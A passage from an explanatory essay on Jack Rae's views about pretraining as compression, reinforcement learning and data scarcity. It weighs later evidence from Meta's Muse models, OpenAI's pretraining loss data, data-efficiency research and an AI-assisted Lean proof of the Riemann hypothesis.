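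These impressions can both be accurate. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the task 12% of the time. At 95% per step, it finishes 36% of the time, and at 99%, 82%. A developer who measures single steps therefore sees gradual progress, while a user who needs the whole task done sees the tool go from useless to good.

Rae gave no numbers for the internal trend. Google's press team had approached the host, Nathan Labenz, about scheduling the interview, so it was partly promotional. The claim also doesn't settle the argument about pretraining. A trend can be smooth even if each step takes more resources than the last, or if reinforcement learning makes up for smaller gains elsewhere.

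Marcus drew the opposite lesson from the same months. In early 2025, his *Five ways in which the last 3 months* argued that recent events, above all DeepSeek's rise, had vindicated his 2022 essay. One of the essay's key claims concerned "pure scaling", meaning just adding data and compute. He and Rae were closer on this point than talk of a wall suggests, since Gopher's team had doubted in 2021 that scale alone would fix mathematics. But Marcus counted the need for something beyond scale as evidence of a wall, while Rae regarded reinforcement learning as the next stage of steady progress with the same kind of model.

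### "Not the only component"

Rae still held the compression view he had presented at Stanford. In the April interview he called pretraining the one area where he had strong theoretical conviction. If a model compressed text to its entropy, the limit set by the text's real unpredictability, it would have the best possible model of the process that generates text. But he qualified this idea more sharply than he had in his 2023 abstract. Even this perfect compressor "is not what we really want for AGI", he said, because a useful system has to follow instructions, carry out tasks no one has done before and cope with unfamiliar environments. Although he had spent most of his career on pretraining, he said it was "not the only component to building AGI".

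Rae thought that pretraining gives a model a huge range of behaviours, including good and bad reasoning, because all of them occur in the data, and that post-training discards most of these to concentrate on a few useful ones. Labenz asked whether post-training could also teach fundamentally new concepts. "My sense is they have to," Rae answered, because a system can't surpass people at critical tasks merely by rearranging what it learned from imitating them. He hoped reinforcement learning would combine primitive skills into more advanced ones, and said he would bet on the new skills coming from that stage.

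This argument is about what AGI would require. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning was already teaching new skills in April 2025, and Rae called the question an exciting research direction. One difficulty is that a reward contains little information. A verdict of right or wrong provides at most one bit per attempt, however long the attempt. By comparison, 10,000 tokens of new text contain about 28,000 bits at Chinchilla's loss of about 2.8 bits per token. Many of those bits are useless for any given purpose, while the reward's single bit concerns exactly what the developer wants. The comparison therefore doesn't rule out that reinforcement learning can teach new skills, but it does suggest that it is a slow way to acquire broad knowledge.

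Rae named several other pieces of unfinished work:

- **Memory.** He had started at DeepMind in 2014 on episodic memory, the memory of particular events, and was impressed that models could now take in a million tokens or more at once. He still didn't think memory was "solved". He expected a future system to draw on DeepMind's older designs with external memories.
- **Agents.** Models needed to act in open-ended settings with many tools. Records of how people carry out whole tasks would be valuable training data, he thought, though he said agents weren't his area of expertise.
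- **Other kinds of data.** Rae wanted models to learn from text, images, audio and video together. Developers had sensibly started with text, which is plentiful and dense in knowledge. For a specialised source such as genomic data, he would ask how much the model's existing knowledge helps with the new task. If it helps little, the model may do better to call a separate expert system.

Rae recommended images and video because they give a model a deeper understanding of the world. They would also add to the stock of training data, but he did not present them as a way around a shortage of text. He did not think these gaps put AGI far off. He said current systems already felt like AGI to him, and he expected the rest "quite fast", without giving a date.

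### Ramanujan's textbook

Rae ended the June talk with the example of Srinivasa Ramanujan, the early twentieth-century Indian mathematician. As Rae tells it, Ramanujan had a single mathematics textbook and no contact with the mathematical community, yet he invented an enormous amount of mathematics by thinking deeply about what he had. Rae wants a model that is "incredibly data efficient" in the same way and spends millions of tokens or more building up knowledge from a small source. If a model could learn far more from each text by thinking about it, the size of the internet would matter less. This is the closest Rae came in public to an answer to the shortage of data, though he didn't offer it as a rebuttal of Sutskever.

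How well this works depends on the subject. Mathematics suits it because new results follow from old ones, and a model can often check its own steps. Programming is similar, since a model can run its code. In these fields a developer can use problems, a checker and computing power to make training data without new human text. But Gopher could not have worked out who won the 2021 US Open, however long it reasoned, because the answer didn't follow from anything in its training data. For facts about the world, a model still needs data, a search tool or an experiment.

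Rae's explanation of why thinking works implies that it also depends on what a model learned in pretraining. He said that people describe how they work through problems in essays and online discussions, so a pretrained model has already learned from many examples of reasoning. That is why asking a model to think step by step worked before anyone trained it to do so. Paying people to write down their thoughts had been much less useful, because people find it hard to describe their thinking faithfully on demand.

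Reinforcement learning similarly depends on what the pretrained model can already do. If the model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts, 200 attempts have a 98% chance of producing at least one success to reward. If it never solves the problem, training has no correct attempt to reinforce. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) proposes three scaling laws that relate pretraining to a model's chance of solving problems, such as math problems, within a given number of attempts. To the extent that such laws hold, a developer can estimate how many successes a pretraining run will give reinforcement learning to build on.

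Noam Brown, who works on reasoning at OpenAI, said in the interview *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* that a model, like an animal or a person, may need a certain level of quick, intuitive ability before slow thinking helps it. Labenz raised a possible example with Rae, DeepSeek's report that it had failed to make reinforcement learning work on smaller models. Rae found the report believable but blamed the difficulty of the engineering. When five things are broken, he said, fixing one changes nothing, and people give up. Both explanations could be true, but later successes with small models would favour Rae's.

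The comparison with Ramanujan also leaves out how much a language model has read before it starts to think. Someone who read 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, for 60 years would read about 3.5 billion tokens. Chinchilla trained on 400 times as many. In November 2025, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Sutskever said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". A longer chain of thought can draw more conclusions from what a model has learned, but it doesn't make the original learning more efficient. The model also doesn't keep those conclusions for the next problem unless a developer trains it on them or gives it somewhere to store them, so Rae's Ramanujan would also need the memory system that Rae said was still missing.

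## Rae at Meta and the evidence since, mid-2025 to 2026

Rae left Google soon after his June 2025 talk. On 11 June, Bloomberg Law's *Meta Taps Top Researchers From Google, Sesame for New AI Lab (3)* (2025) cited unnamed people who expected him to join a new Meta team working towards AGI. When Meta founded the team as Meta Superintelligence Labs, The Decoder listed him among the hires. Meta had fallen behind its competitors with its Llama 4 models, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company would invest "hundreds of billions" of dollars over the long term.

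Rae himself has said almost nothing publicly since then about pretraining, reinforcement learning or data, so it's unclear whether he still holds the views he gave in 2025. Meta and its competitors have published a good deal that bears on them.

### Meta's account of Muse Spark

Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from the new group, on 8 April 2026, and Rae lists it among his work. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) gives Meta's account, rather than Rae's own, of how the model improves with pretraining, reinforcement learning and test-time compute.

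Meta says it spent nine months rebuilding its pretraining methods. To measure the benefit, it fitted a scaling law to a series of small models and compared how much training compute different recipes need to reach the same performance. The new recipe needed less than a tenth of the compute of Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's previous model. Meta credits improvements to the network design, optimiser and data selection, but doesn't say how much each contributed.

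The tenfold saving, which Fortune (2026) reported as Meta's claim, is large, but the baseline was a model that had disappointed. Meta also says Muse Spark is much more efficient than the leading base models "available for comparison", which presumably leaves out its main competitors' unreleased base models. According to *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Meta disclosed neither the parameter count nor the training data, and Muse Spark ranked fourth on a widely used index of model performance. Without a token count, outsiders can't tell whether the model learns more from each token under the new recipe. The saving could come from doing less arithmetic per token, which reduces compute but not the amount of text needed.

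For reinforcement learning, Meta plots the chance of solving a problem in a single attempt, and the chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts, against the number of training steps. Both rise with the logarithm of the number of steps, so training has to keep doubling to produce about the same gain. Accuracy also rises smoothly on tasks that Meta kept out of training. Rae had described a similarly predictable trend inside Google but gave no figures, so Meta's curves are useful support from a second company.

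A rise in the 16-attempt curve could mean that reinforcement learning taught the model new skills, as Rae bet it would, or only that the model became more consistent at something it could already do. A model that solves a problem in 2% of its attempts has a 28% chance of at least one success in 16. If training raises the rate to 10%, the chance becomes 81%. To show a new skill, Meta would need the trained model to solve problems that the pretrained model fails even after thousands of attempts.

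Meta also trained the model to think efficiently by rewarding correct answers and penalising long thinking. On AIME, a mathematics contest for high-school students, the model first improved by thinking for longer. The penalty then pushed it to solve problems with far fewer tokens. After that, it lengthened its reasoning again and scored even higher. This training was a direct attempt to reduce the overthinking that Rae had conceded in Google's models.

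A "Contemplating" mode for the hardest problems, comparable to Google's Deep Think, runs several agents in parallel. It scored 58% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. Meta reports better results from parallel agents than from one agent thinking for longer, at a comparable waiting time, but the comparison doesn't hold total compute constant.

### Did larger pretraining runs keep paying off?

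When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals wrote on X that the jump from Gemini 2.5 was as big as any the team had seen. He rejected the belief that scaling was over and saw "no walls in sight" for pretraining. Google didn't publish the training losses or the compute behind the claim, and readers can't tell from a finished model's test scores how much of the improvement came from pretraining and how much from later training.

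Ilya Sutskever made the opposite case the same month in his interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He called 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and said the field was returning to an age of research, this time with much bigger computers. Scaling had appealed to companies, he said, because more data and compute reliably produced a better model, which made it a low-risk way to spend money. But the data is finite, and he doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He thought the deeper problem was that models generalise poorly.

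Gemini 3's success is consistent with Sutskever's argument, because he expected larger runs to make some difference and would count a better training method as research. Settling the dispute would require knowing how far the loss fell and how much of the fall came from compute.

OpenAI supplied the first half of that a year later, in November 2026, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published pretraining losses for its models as part of a proposal that laboratories use loss to help pace AI development. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed these losses for METR, a group that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same text. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then at a rate of about 0.156 a year from February 2026, seven times as fast. At that rate,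 OpenAI would match the improvement of the previous three years in about five months.

This is strong evidence against the claim that pretraining had stopped improving. The slow stretch before 2026 fits the reports of disappointment in 2024. The analysis is weaker evidence about why loss later fell faster, because it plots loss against release date, not compute. Bigger runs, better methods or both could explain the change. The test text comes from OpenAI's own codebase, so newer models may do better partly because OpenAI trained them on more code. The steep part of the trend covers less than a year.

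Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling-law paper and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the loss of Anthropic's models has also fallen over time. He treats loss as a measure of compression, as Rae did at Stanford, and says it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

In October 2026 Google credited more compute and organisational investment for Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score on the company's internal capability index, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). This supports the view that spending more still produces a better model. It is weaker evidence about pretraining in particular, since the extra compute may have gone into reinforcement learning, and "organisational investment" could mean many things.

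Other figures for OpenAI models support Rae's statement that compression alone is not enough. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with o3, a later reasoning model. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. Two models can compress text about equally well and still differ greatly in what they can do.

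Rae's more ambitious claim was that gains from pretraining and thinking multiply. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), published in October, comes closer to testing this than the chart he showed in 2025. Meta compared Muse Spark 1.3 with Muse Wonder Full, which has a larger and stronger base model, at several levels of thinking effort. It tested both models on tasks like those it had targeted in post-training and on tasks it hadn't targeted. When the two models scored the same on the first group, Muse Wonder Full scored higher on the second. Meta attributes this to the stronger base model, which it says helps gains from post-training carry over to other tasks.

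If Meta is right about the cause, this supports Rae's view that pretraining remains worthwhile even when post-training produces much of the visible progress. It also suggests that scale can reduce the weakness in generalisation that worries Sutskever. But Meta says both models improved similarly on unfamiliar tasks with more thinking. If the gains multiplied, the stronger model should benefit more from the extra thinking. On Meta's chart, the gains look closer to additive. The two models probably also differ in their post-training, and test scores have a ceiling, so a multiplicative effect could still exist on some other measure.

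### Training when text is limited

Sebastian Borgeaud, who led Gemini 3's pretraining and had worked with Rae on Gopher, RETRO and Chinchilla, largely agreed with Sutskever about data. On The MAD Podcast in December 2025, he said that the field was moving from effectively unlimited data to limited data, and that this changed which research was useful. He compared this to earlier work on image recognition, when researchers had a fixed dataset and had to get as much from it as they could.

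The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 don't cover this case well, because they assume a steady supply of new text. In a review titled *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, Weng (2026) places both under a "data-infinite" heading and treats the data-limited regime separately. The practical question in that regime is how far a developer can use extra compute to make up for missing text.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, studied this by fixing the training set at 200 million tokens and ignoring the cost of training. The obvious approach is to repeat the text many times and enlarge the model. Past a certain point this makes the model worse on new text, because it starts to memorise its training data. The researchers made three changes:

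- They greatly strengthened weight decay, which keeps pulling the parameters towards zero and so discourages memorisation. The best setting was about 30 times the usual one. With it, larger models kept getting better.
- They trained several models independently on the same text and combined their predictions. Such a group, called an ensemble, can beat a single very large model because its members make different mistakes.
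- They extended the fitted curves to estimate the loss that unlimited parameters and unlimited ensemble members would reach.

By this estimate, the best method needs 5.17 times less data than the standard approach to reach the same loss. Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, so the researchers also trained a single model to imitate one. That model was an eighth of the ensemble's size and kept 83% of the benefit.

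Using 5.17 times less data would only postpone the exhaustion of public text, by a little under two years if datasets keep growing 2.4-fold a year, as Villalobos and colleagues assumed. The delay may be even shorter, because their estimate of the stock already allows for training on the same text several times.

The experiment was also tiny; Chinchilla trained on 7,000 times as many tokens. The figure of 5.17 comes from the end of a fitted curve, which no actual model reached. The researchers' data scaling laws predict that the saving persists with more text, but trillions of tokens would be an enormous extrapolation. Training many copies of a frontier model would also cost far more than training many small models. The result shows that standard methods waste a lot of what is in a small dataset, but how much they waste at the scale of Gemini or Muse Spark remains uncertain.

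Developers can also improve the text they have. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models with combinations of public training recipes and datasets, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than by loss, which isn't comparable between models trained on different text. Newer data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes by a factor of 3.7.

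The largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, about 1/59,000 of Chinchilla's compute, which may have been too little to show the benefit of some improvements to model design. Still, the result fits what Rae's team found when it cleaned the web pages for Gopher. It also means that the number of available tokens is a poor guide to when progress must stop. Better selection makes each token more useful, but usually by discarding text, which leaves less to train on.

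### The Riemann hypothesis as a test of deep thinking

Rae hoped that a model could extend human knowledge by thinking for a very long time, as Ramanujan did with one textbook. AI Engineer summarises his longer-term ambition as sustained reasoning on hard research problems. This was mostly speculation in 2025, but by the end of 2026 AI had done it in mathematics.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

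This supports Rae's hope. Mathematicians had failed to prove the conjecture for more than 160 years, so Claude couldn't have copied the proof from its training text and had to reason its way there from existing mathematics. At even ten tokens a line, the first version of the proof contains about 170 million tokens, not counting failed attempts, which is well beyond the "millions" Rae had talked about. The proof is also consistent with his bet on reinforcement learning as the source of new skills, but we can't tell from it which stage of training supplied them.

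It doesn't show that Claude can learn from little data. Unlike Ramanujan, Claude had trained on far more text than any mathematician could read, almost certainly including much of the published work on prime numbers. An expert also guided it.

A test of Rae's idea would restrict the model's training data. A lab could train one model on a small collection of mathematics and another on a large one, give both the same large amount of compute for thinking, and measure how much of the gap the first model closes. The experiment by Kim and colleagues is closer to this than the Riemann proof is, although they used the extra compute for training rather than thinking.
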